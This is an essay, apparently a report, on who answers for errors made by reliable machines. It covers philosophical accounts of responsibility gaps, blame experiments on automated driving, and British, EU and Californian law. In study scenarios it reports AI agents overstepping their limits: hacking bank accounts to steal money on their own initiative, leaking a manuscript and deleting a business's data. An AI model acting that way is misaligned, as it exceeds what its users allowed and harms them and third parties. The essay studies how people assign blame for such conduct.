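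Suppose that Carol writes software that speeds a car up when its sensors detect a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the sensors misread a brief gap in the fog as a clear road, and the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must both answer for it, along with any testers, regulators and designers who contributed. How much each contributed may affect whom the victims should ask first, but not whether each of them has to answer.

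Nobody has the time to question everyone who is answerable, and picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that one of them can come forward. She was already answerable, so she isn't inventing a responsibility, and because she volunteers, others can hold her answerable without treating her unfairly.

One objection comes from David Shoemaker, who ties answerability to a person's judgement. On his view, someone who looks back on a harm and finds nothing she should have decided differently has nothing to answer for. Baum and colleagues, one of whom is Kiener, reply that her earlier chance to take precautions is enough to make her answerable, because people can ask what she did with it. That seems right, although her answer may be very short. Kiener's model answer is "I did my best, but I failed", where the speaker failed for reasons beyond her control.

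People who understand a gap as an absence of blame will say that Kiener has changed the subject. He asks them why anyone would still need blame once everybody involved has given a proper answer. He thinks blame may be appropriate if the answers reveal a fault, and that otherwise nothing is missing. This reply works only if there is a standard for what counts as a fault. For a machine that everyone knows will sometimes fail, the standard has to specify how often the machine may fail.

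### Who decides how often a machine may fail?

Simpson and Müller call this standard the tolerance level, the reliability a product ought to have considering what it is good for, what greater safety would cost and who would suffer if it failed. Their first example is a bridge that collapses. If it collapsed because someone drove a 7-ton truck over it despite a 5-ton limit, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably so is the official who inspected the work. But if the cause was rain expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because building a stronger bridge would have used money that could do more good elsewhere.

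A bridge either meets the standard or it doesn't, but for some products a single failure doesn't show whether the standard has been met. Simpson and Müller use the example of the malaria drug mefloquine, and suppose that the standard allows it to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000. A man who hallucinates after taking it can't tell from his own case whether the drug meets that standard. Someone has to count the cases across all patients.

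If the drug does meet the standard, Simpson and Müller hold that nobody is to blame for his hallucinations, because nobody can be to blame for failing to do more than was required. The company may still owe him compensation. Simpson and Müller borrow the philosopher Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five workers towards one infringes that worker's right not to be killed, but doesn't violate it if diverting the trolley was permissible. In the same way, a tolerated error can deprive a person of something he had a right to, although nobody wronged him.

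Simpson and Müller require that autonomous weapons expose civilians to less risk of unjust death than a human army would, and that the risk be as low as is technically feasible. If public authorities fail to set a proper standard, they are to blame for deaths that a proper standard would have ruled out. Engineers are to blame if they build weapons that fall below the standard, and commanders if they use the weapons outside the conditions the standard assumes.

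The most serious objection is that a low average risk can be unjustly distributed. Simpson and Müller discuss an example of James Lenman's in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 will probably die. One policy halves everybody's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but raises it fivefold for the remaining million, leaving 11. The second policy saves more lives, but it puts a million people in greater danger for the benefit of the rest. Simpson and Müller agree that this is objectionable, but reply that weapons meeting their conditions don't impose such a trade-off on civilians, because the civilians' own risk also goes down, even if the attacking army's soldiers gain more.

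Their second condition is hard to reconcile with their bridge example. A bridge that could survive the 300-year rain was technically feasible, but they thought it reasonable not to build it. Perhaps weapons call for a stricter rule because the people in danger never agreed to the risk. For most machines, "as low as is reasonable given the cost" seems a better standard.

### Nine thousand harms avoided, one thousand left

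Suppose a chain of pharmacies fills ten million prescriptions a year. Its pharmacists used to give the wrong medicine or dose once in 1,000 prescriptions, and each error made a patient ill. The chain now uses a machine that errs once in 10,000, and the pharmacists hand over whatever it prepares. The machine cuts the number of patients who fall ill from 10,000 a year to 1,000.

If the machine's errors are unrelated to the pharmacists', the pharmacists would have made a mistake with only about one of the remaining 1,000 patients. The other 999 are ill because of the change, while 9,999 of the 10,000 patients whom the pharmacists would have harmed are well. If the machine erred only on prescriptions that the pharmacists would have got wrong too, such as illegible ones, all 1,000 would instead be patients whom it failed to save.

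Nobody could have known in advance who would be in which group, so when the chain introduced the machine, it could have truthfully told every patient that her risk was about to fall by 90%. This is the justification that Simpson and Müller require, and it applies to the 999 too, although it may be little comfort to them now.

It would fail if the errors were concentrated in one group. Suppose that all of them affect children, who receive 5% of the prescriptions. The machine then makes 1,000 errors in 500,000 children's prescriptions, or one in 500, while the pharmacists would have made 500. The overall figures are unchanged, but the machine has doubled the danger to children while making adults safer. The chain is at fault if it knew this or should have checked.

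The comparison with pharmacists can also mislead. Perhaps they made one error in 1,000 only because the chain had cut their numbers, and properly staffed pharmacies make one in 20,000. The machine would then cause twice as many illnesses as proper staffing. A company shouldn't be able to make its machine acceptable by first cutting staff so far that its pharmacists make more errors.

Now suppose the maker has released an update that would halve the errors at little cost, and the chain hasn't bothered to install it. Half of the 1,000 illnesses are the chain's fault, but perhaps nobody will ever find out which half. Each patient can say only that an updated machine would have had an even chance of getting her prescription right.

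A single error doesn't show whether anything has changed, so somebody also has to count the errors. If nothing has changed and the errors are independent, the yearly total will be between 940 and 1,060 in about 19 years out of 20. A total of 1,040 is therefore no cause for alarm, but a total of 1,150 almost certainly means that something has changed, and anyone who saw that figure and did nothing would be to blame for what followed.

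### What the thousand patients are owed

Suppose, though, that the chain has done everything properly. The patients who fell ill still have claims on it, and on some other people.

The patient can ask for an explanation. The pharmacist can describe what she handed over and why she trusted the machine. Giubilini notes that healthcare workers accept duties of care that others don't have, so she can't dismiss the matter as a passer-by could. But only the pharmacy chain can explain why it uses the machine and how it decided that one error in 10,000 was acceptable, and only the maker may know what went wrong this time. The chain should answer first and bring in the others, so that a sick person doesn't have to chase them. It chose the machine, it has the records, and the patient is already its customer. These are good reasons to single it out, and they remove much of Kiener's dilemma.

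An apology is harder to get right. The chain can't truthfully say that it was careless, but it can say that it owed the patient the right medicine, gave her the wrong one, and is sorry. Because she is probably one of the 999 who would have been fine without the machine, the chain shouldn't mention the 9,000 illnesses prevented unless she asks why it uses the machine. The pharmacist may want to apologise as well, but the chain shouldn't send her to do it alone.

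Patients harmed by the errors that remain should be compensated whether or not anyone is at fault. All the chain's patients gain from the lower risk, while 1,000 of them are made ill by those errors. If the average illness costs a patient $10,000, compensating them all would cost $10 million a year, or $1 per prescription. It would be hard to justify leaving 1,000 people with such losses to save everyone else a dollar. The chain should pay because it can spread the cost, whatever the law requires. The pharmacist shouldn't have to pay anything.

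Repair means treating the patient and finding out whether her prescription has exposed a fault that will recur. Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who thought that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A parent who couldn't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or make it up to them in some other way. The chain had a duty to guard against wrong doses, so when it fails, it should do the next best thing, which is to limit the damage and prevent a repetition. Preventing a repetition matters more with a machine than with a tired pharmacist who makes a mistake once, because a machine that misreads a certain abbreviation may do so in every branch until the maker corrects it.

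### Could a gap be a good thing?

The philosophers Munch, Mainz and Bjerring argue that there is some reason to welcome responsibility gaps, because it is bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing. Unlike Danaher's argument, which was about sparing people the burden of tragic choices, theirs doesn't require the choice to be tragic or the person to feel bad about it. A pharmacist who carelessly poisons someone is worse off for being guilty of it, even if she never thinks about it again.

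*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) applies a similar idea to war. It points out that young adults carry much of the moral burden of their country's wars, and that weapons which reliably kept to the laws of war would relieve them of some of it. But it also accepts, following Simpson and Müller, that responsibility for a weapon's mistakes would pass to other people, such as its operator or a defence contractor. This would not leave a responsibility gap, and it might be an improvement, since a contractor has years to think about a decision that a soldier must make in seconds.

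The argument is strong in the pharmacy example. Suppose that carelessness caused 2,000 of the pharmacists' 10,000 errors. The machine spares them from doing wrong 2,000 times a year, which is good for them as well as for their patients. But this is good because most of those errors no longer happen, not because there is a responsibility gap. When an error doesn't happen, there is nothing for anyone to be responsible for.

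The argument is much weaker when the wrong still happens but no one is responsible for it. The person who would have been guilty benefits, and the victim loses someone to hold to account. A person can usually avoid guilt by taking care, while the victim had no such choice. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring claim only that there is one reason in favour of gaps, which other reasons may outweigh. The victim's interests will often outweigh it.

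### Who is responsible for the gap?

Even if nobody is responsible for a harm, somebody may be responsible for the fact that nobody is. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair never assigned it, there is no reviewer to hold responsible, and the chair is responsible for that.

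They count someone as responsible for a bad outcome if she could have made sure it didn't happen, whatever the others did afterwards. In one example, two factories on a river each have 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms will kill the fish. Factory A decides first whether to dump its pollutant, and factory B decides next, knowing what A did.

Suppose A dumps its pollutant. B can no longer save the fish, so B isn't responsible for their deaths. A couldn't have guaranteed their survival either, since B might have dumped its own pollutant anyway. By this definition, nobody is responsible for the dead fish. But if A had held back, the fish would either have lived or have died because of B, who could then have saved them. A is therefore responsible for the gap, because A could have guaranteed that there wouldn't be one.

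With three factories, there can be cases in which nobody is responsible for the gap either, but somebody is responsible for this second gap. Jiang and Naumov proved that such a series of gaps always ends. If *n* agents each act once, one after another, then whenever things go wrong, at least one of them is responsible at some level no higher than *n*. Deciding whether *d* levels are enough for a given arrangement is Π₂d₊₁-complete, which puts it in a series of problem classes that computer scientists believe get harder at each step.

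The theorem offers limited reassurance because the responsible agent it guarantees may be the machine, if the machine counts as an agent. Suppose the pharmacy chain first installs the machine, which then chooses a wrong dose. The machine is responsible under the definition because it could have guaranteed the right dose by choosing it, but this doesn't help the patient. The definition also ignores the downsides of preventing an outcome. A regulator could guarantee that no machine ever gives a wrong dose by banning them all, but that would bring back 9,000 illnesses a year.

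The idea is still useful for people who set up organisations. The pharmacy chain can't ensure that every error will have a culprit, and shouldn't try, but it can ensure that every patient has somebody to complain to who has the records and the authority to pay compensation. If it never appointed such a person, and each department sends patients to another, the chain's managers are responsible for that. Jiang and Naumov add that fixing the order in which people decide can shrink a gap, because those who decide later know more. Give-way signs fix the order for drivers at a junction.

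### When the user sets the rules

The inspector and the pharmacist each use a machine that other people chose, tested and adjusted. The research-group leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence chooses the agent herself, writes its instructions and decides how often to read its logs. As well as being the user, she does much of what the factory's manager and engineer did.

Baum and colleagues consider a case in which a user's agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. If the user gave careless instructions or never looked at what the agent was doing, she may be to blame. If her instructions were clear and the agent failed to follow them, its provider has to answer for the mistake. If she did everything her role required and the agent still caused harm, she has to answer to the colleague who was harmed, but she isn't to blame. More than one party may have to answer for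 the same mistake, and each answers for all of it. They leave open who should pay.

She also has to decide how many errors to tolerate, whether she realises it or not. An agent that works eight hours a day at 40 items an hour handles about 80,000 items in a working year. At one error in 10,000, it will get about eight wrong. That may be fewer than a human secretary would, but if one of those errors could expose a patient's records or ruin a student's thesis, she ought not to give the agent such items.

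Counting errors doesn't always work, though. In another of Baum and colleagues' examples, the agent declines a series of meetings, each for a sensible reason, and a student gradually loses all contact with her supervisor. No single refusal was a mistake, so serious harm can occur even when the error rate is zero. The leader would have to look at the whole pattern to notice the harm, and she is probably the only person who can.

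Baum and colleagues set aside the hardest case, in which several people's agents deal with one another. Two agents might each follow reasonable instructions and still reach an arrangement that harms a third person. Even if each agent has an excellent record on its own, that is little evidence of how the two behave together. Until someone has tested them together, nobody can defend the harm as a tolerated error, and the people who let the agents negotiate have to defend that decision instead.

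## How do the public and the law divide responsibility between user and machine?

Other people may blame a user even when she has done nothing wrong, and if they are jurors, their blame can cost her money. Most experiments on how outsiders assign blame involve cars, because people and machines can share the driving in several ways.

### Two drivers and one crash

Awad and colleagues (2020) had 786 people read about crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup meant to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Either could be a human or a machine. In one type of crash, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing. Both had made a mistake, yet on a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine for blame and causal responsibility.

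People also judged the machine less harshly when a human was on board. A machine that drove into the pedestrian scored 68 when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was a person, although it did the same thing in both cases.

In the other type of crash, the main driver was on a safe course until the backup swerved into the pedestrian. People blamed whoever had swerved, by a margin of about 64 points, and hardly cared whether that was the human or the machine. So a human backup gets more blame than the machine for failing to step in, and far more for stepping in wrongly. The difference for failing to step in may be small, though, since in the last of the five studies, with 2,000 people, the human's blame score was less than three points higher than the machine's.

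Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked whether people make allowances for a driver who could hardly have prevented the crash. Each of their 250 participants read one of five versions of a story. A partly automated car that has driven well for a long time meets a situation it can't handle and signals the driver to take over immediately. She fails to, and the car crashes. In one version she had been watching the road attentively. In the others she had been looking for a podcast, reading the news, or daydreaming for a shorter or longer time.

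Participants in Beckers and colleagues' study understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash. This understanding had no measurable effect on how responsible they held her, but distraction itself added about ten points to her rating, whether she had chosen to look away or her mind had wandered. In their statistical model, her rating was more than 50 points out of 100 above the manufacturer's in every version of the scenario.

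Some of this blame is defensible, although Beckers and colleagues think it may be unreasonable. They deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense, so a participant could give the driver a high rating just because watching the road was her job. And a driver who reads the news for several minutes has made herself unable to respond, so people can trace the crash to that choice. The ratings of the attentive driver are harder to defend, because she did what her role required and then had no time to do more.

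### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to a machine can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, even if she barely controlled it, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

This is almost the reverse of a responsibility gap, because people blame someone who deserves only part of the blame or none of it.

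In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the backup driver had been distracted by her phone, but they also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little to keep its drivers alert. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but she was the only one to face a criminal charge for a failure to which several people had contributed.

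An employer can create a crumple zone without intending to, by giving someone a stop button and too little time to use it. After an accident, the button makes it look as if the person had been in control.

### When the machine can't be a defendant

People don't always blame drivers more than machines. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a person and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a rule, regardless of whether it was the person or the machine. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. Drivers may receive extra blame more because they supervise the machine than because they are human.

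With AI agents, much depends on who chose the method. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told about 160 people that an AI system had stolen money by hacking into bank accounts. The versions differed in how much the user had asked for:

| What the user told the AI | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
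| To make money | 50 | 74 |
| Neither (the AI chose both the goal and the method) | 49 | 73 |

The user's blame fell sharply when the AI chose the method, but no further when it also chose the goal. People still gave her about 49 points out of 100 for a theft she had neither ordered nor suggested. Perhaps they thought she should have supervised the AI more closely or not used it at all.

A court can't assign fault to an AI system, because it can't be a defendant. To find out who would be given the AI's share of the blame, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases. In one, a cloned voice helped to fake a kidnapping. In the others, an AI system produced a harmful diet plan, leaked an author's manuscript or deleted a business's data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself.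 Then they learned that an AI can't legally be at fault and divided it again among the other three.

In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. That produced 97 verdicts with a share to reassign. In 71 of those (73%), at least part of the AI's share went to the user or the victim. One juror's figures for the manuscript case changed like this:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
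|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The 73% overstates the problem because it counts any verdict in which the company didn't take over the AI's whole share, even if the juror simply scaled up the other three shares to replace it. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for that, jurors still moved extra fault to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%), including 16 in which some went to the user. So most jurors who blame an AI don't shift extra blame to its user when they can no longer blame the AI, but a substantial minority do.

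Nguyen and colleagues suggest making negligent deployers and users "jointly and severally" liable, so that a victim could collect the whole award from any one of them. This would help a victim when the jury has put too much of the fault on a user with no money. But it could hurt a user who was slightly careless, since she might have to pay the company's share as well as her own if the company has gone bankrupt.

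### The car that drives itself and the car that needs watching

Britain has passed a law that relieves the user of most of this responsibility. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge" is someone who sits in an authorised self-driving vehicle, in a position to control it but not controlling it, while its self-driving feature is on. She commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives, for example if it runs a red light.

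Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* explains that while the self-driving feature is engaged, responsibility for how the vehicle drives passes to a company that the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity. Whoever runs the vehicle keeps other duties. If an automated lorry leaves its depot with mud on a sensor and fails to detect another vehicle, investigators will want to know who let it out in that state, as well as whether the software failed.

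The user's immunity has limits, and most of them match the conditions under which it is reasonable not to intervene. The vehicle can issue a "transition demand" for her to take over within a set period. Her immunity ends when that period does, except in the case of certain failures by the vehicle. If she takes over and then crashes because of something the vehicle did earlier, she is still immune unless her own driving fell below that of a careful and competent driver. She loses her immunity if she tampers with the vehicle so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to. The immunity covers only how the vehicle is driven, so it gives her no defence to a charge about her own condition, such as being drunk.

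Under one provision, a user keeps her immunity if the government withdraws the vehicle's authorisation and she couldn't reasonably have heard about it. Her immunity then depends on the evidence she had that the vehicle was fit to drive itself, even if that evidence was out of date.

Under the first part of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can be authorised only if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally" in the places and circumstances it is meant for. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* quotes the standard as a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, this is much higher than the standard of the average driver. So the law compares the machine with a good driver, not with the particular person in the seat, who may be better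 or worse.

These protections do not apply yet. The detailed safety standard was still a draft in October 2026 and needs Parliament's approval. The government plans to bring the Act fully into effect in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*. Moran (2025) reports in *Driverless cars arrival on UK roads delayed until 2027* that, in the meantime, Britain permits some limited self-driving features but a driver must remain in control.

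The crash described by Beckers and colleagues shows the difference most clearly. In an authorised vehicle, the driver who was suddenly told to take over would be immune until the transition period ended. In a car that only assists her, which might handle an ordinary motorway just as well, she remains the driver throughout, and the manufacturer's terms of use probably require her to be ready to take over at any moment.

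The Act's immunity covers criminal charges. Compensation falls under a separate 2018 act, which, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*, made insurers responsible for paying the victims of accidents involving automated vehicles. The victim doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless.

### Oversight as a legal duty

The European Union instead requires people to watch over certain machines. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act obliges the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for, so software that sorts job applications is still high-risk even if it is very accurate. Other examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include credit scoring that can deny someone a loan and safety components in robot-assisted surgery.

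The third paragraph of *Article 14* lets the amount of oversight vary with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. It doesn't list reliability, although a system that rarely errs presumably poses less risk. But a more autonomous system calls for more oversight, even if it acts well.

The law places these duties on the system's maker and the organisation that deploys it, not on the person monitoring it. The maker has to help her stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support them. This could protect her from being blamed for failures she had little power to prevent, since an employer who gave her more alerts than she could check would arguably have failed in its own duty.

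But the AI Act leaves it to national law and her employer to decide whether she is to blame if she had the training and the time and still let a wrong output stand. The Act also assumes that oversight helps, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that giving a person the final say over a better machine often lowers accuracy. A deployer could comply by assigning someone to monitor the system's overall performance, if that counts as effective oversight for that system.

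The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed these duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its maker significantly changes the design.

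### Paying for the machine's errors

A second European law, the new Product Liability Directive, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies liable for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

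The victim still has to show that the product was defective, meaning roughly that it was less safe than people were entitled to expect. For a machine that everyone knows will sometimes fail, this raises again Simpson and Müller's question of how often it may fail. Suppose a diagnostic program misses one tumour in 100, far fewer than any doctor, and its maker disclosed this rate. A patient whose tumour it missed may find it hard to prove a defect. If her doctor was also careful, she could get no compensation from either the maker or the doctor. In Britain, a pedestrian hit by an excellent self-driving car would be better off, because an insurer would pay.

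Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor signed the bill that created the provision, AB 316, in October 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, gives the law's purpose as accountability when AI causes harm, and mentions cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

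The bill is narrow because it leaves every other defence in place. A defendant can still argue that she didn't cause the harm, that she couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was more at fault. The bill also doesn't make her liable for harm she took proper care to avoid. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill describes the existing rule, under which people are responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill".

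So the law rejects something like Matthias's argument, in which the machine's independence is itself the excuse, but it doesn't rule out the argument from reliability. In a Californian court, the inspector can't use the defence that the machine decided by itself, but she can still argue that it had an excellent record on parts like this one, that the part looked normal, and that an ordinarily careful inspector would have accepted it too.

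### The doctor who follows and the doctor who overrides

Suppose an AI system checks 1,000 brain scans for bleeding, and ten of them show a bleed. The system catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, or about 50 scans. It is right about 99.9% of the time when it finds nothing, but only about 15% of the time when it flags a scan.

Suppose two radiologists each send home a patient who has a bleed. The first looked at the scan, saw nothing, and noted that the system had found nothing either. The second looked at a scan that the system had flagged and decided that the flag was a false alarm.

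In most legal systems, both cases are about negligence, so the court asks what a reasonably careful radiologist would have done. The first radiologist has a good defence unless the bleed was plain to see. She can't rely on the system's all-clear alone, because reading the scan is still her job, but it supports her own reading. The second radiologist has to explain why she rejected a warning. She may have a good reason, since about 85% of the flags are false, but a bleed is so dangerous that a careful doctor would look very closely, and perhaps ask a colleague, before dismissing a flag.

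Outsiders seem to judge a radiologist more harshly for missing something the AI caught. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, members of the public judged a radiologist being sued by a patient over a missed brain bleed. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, compared with 73% when the AI had spotted it. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were about 64% and 79%. Agreeing with the AI didn't protect the radiologist much compared with having no AI, but disagreeing with it counted against her.

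Some of this is fair, because the second radiologist had more evidence of a bleed. But jurors see only the override that went wrong. A radiologist who correctly dismisses 50 of the 59 scans the system flags will never appear in court over those 50. Missing a bleed that the computer found sounds much worse if jurors aren't told that the computer also flags 50 healthy patients in every thousand. Bernstein and colleagues found that people were more lenient when they learned how often the AI made mistakes, which is the right response.

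If radiologists expect to be judged careless for overriding a flag, they have a reason to follow every flag. Most of the extra work would be wasted, and patients would have more tests than they need. Following every flag would also make radiologists less useful, because hospitals employ them partly to tell the system's true alarms from its false ones. A court can reduce this pressure by asking for the system's separate false-alarm and miss rates on the relevant kind of scan before deciding whether overriding the flag was careless.

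As with the bank's fraud alarms, better software makes overriding harder to justify. If the system flagged only 0.1% of healthy scans, nine flags in ten would be right, and a user would need strong evidence to dismiss one. As the software improves, users bear less responsibility for following it and more for overriding it.

### How closely do these rules follow reliability?

| Rule | Does a more reliable machine reduce the user's responsibility? | Status in December 2026 |
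|---|---|---|
| British immunity for the user-in-charge | Yes, completely, once the vehicle has authorisation | Planned for 2027 |
| British rule for drivers who must supervise | No | In force |
| EU AI Act's oversight duties | Hardly, but they fall on makers and deployers | From December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Not directly; it gives victims someone else to claim from | National laws due by 9 December 2026 |
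| California's section 1714.46 | Yes, through the ordinary question of whether she took care | In force since January 2026 |

Ordinary negligence law follows a machine's reliability most closely, because a court can consider how good the machine was at the time and what the user knew about it. But the people applying the law may be the same people who blamed the attentive driver. The British immunity avoids this problem by settling the matter in advance, which is fairer to someone who needs to know before a journey whether she may stop watching the road.

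A clear line is hard on drivers whose cars fall just short of it. As a driver-assistance system improves, supervising it gets harder, for the reasons Bainbridge gave, but the driver remains fully responsible until her car is good enough to be authorised. Since the law on supervising drivers doesn't adjust for this, prosecutors and juries ought to, by asking whether an attentive driver would have had time to prevent the crash.

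### When the law assumed that the computer was right

All these rules depend on someone knowing how reliable the machine is. In the British Post Office scandal, courts took that for granted.

From 1999 the Post Office made its sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches, keep their accounts on Fujitsu's Horizon system. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make up the missing money and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted about 900 people in cases based on Horizon data, and some went to prison.

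Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished that requirement because it seemed impractical, and courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. A sub-postmaster could in theory supply such evidence, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's errors, and the Post Office repeatedly failed to disclose them. In 2019 the High Court found that the first version of Horizon had been "not remotely robust".

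Even a much better system would not have justified the presumption. Suppose Horizon had got 9,999 out of every 10,000 monthly accounts right. With 12,000 branches, it would still have produced about 14 false shortfalls a year. If sub-postmasters also stole money in 14 cases a year, half of the shortfalls would have been caused by computer errors. A jury told only that Horizon was 99.99% accurate would have thought an innocent defendant almost certainly guilty.

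If people think the inspector's machine is reliable, that helps to excuse her for accepting what it told her. The sub-postmaster was also a user, but Horizon's output was the accusation against her, so the more people trusted it, the guiltier she looked.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. Reform of the presumption itself has been slower. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing it in January 2025. Courts can't demand full proof for every breathalyser and text message, but they could require anyone who relies on a complex system's output to disclose its known faults and its error rate on that kind of record.

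The same difficulty may arise with self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, a person who claims immunity has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and, in most cases, that no transition period had run out. Her best evidence will usually be the car's log, which the manufacturer understands far better than she does. If the log wrongly records that, ten seconds before the crash, the car told her to take over, she will have to persuade a court that the computer made a mistake.
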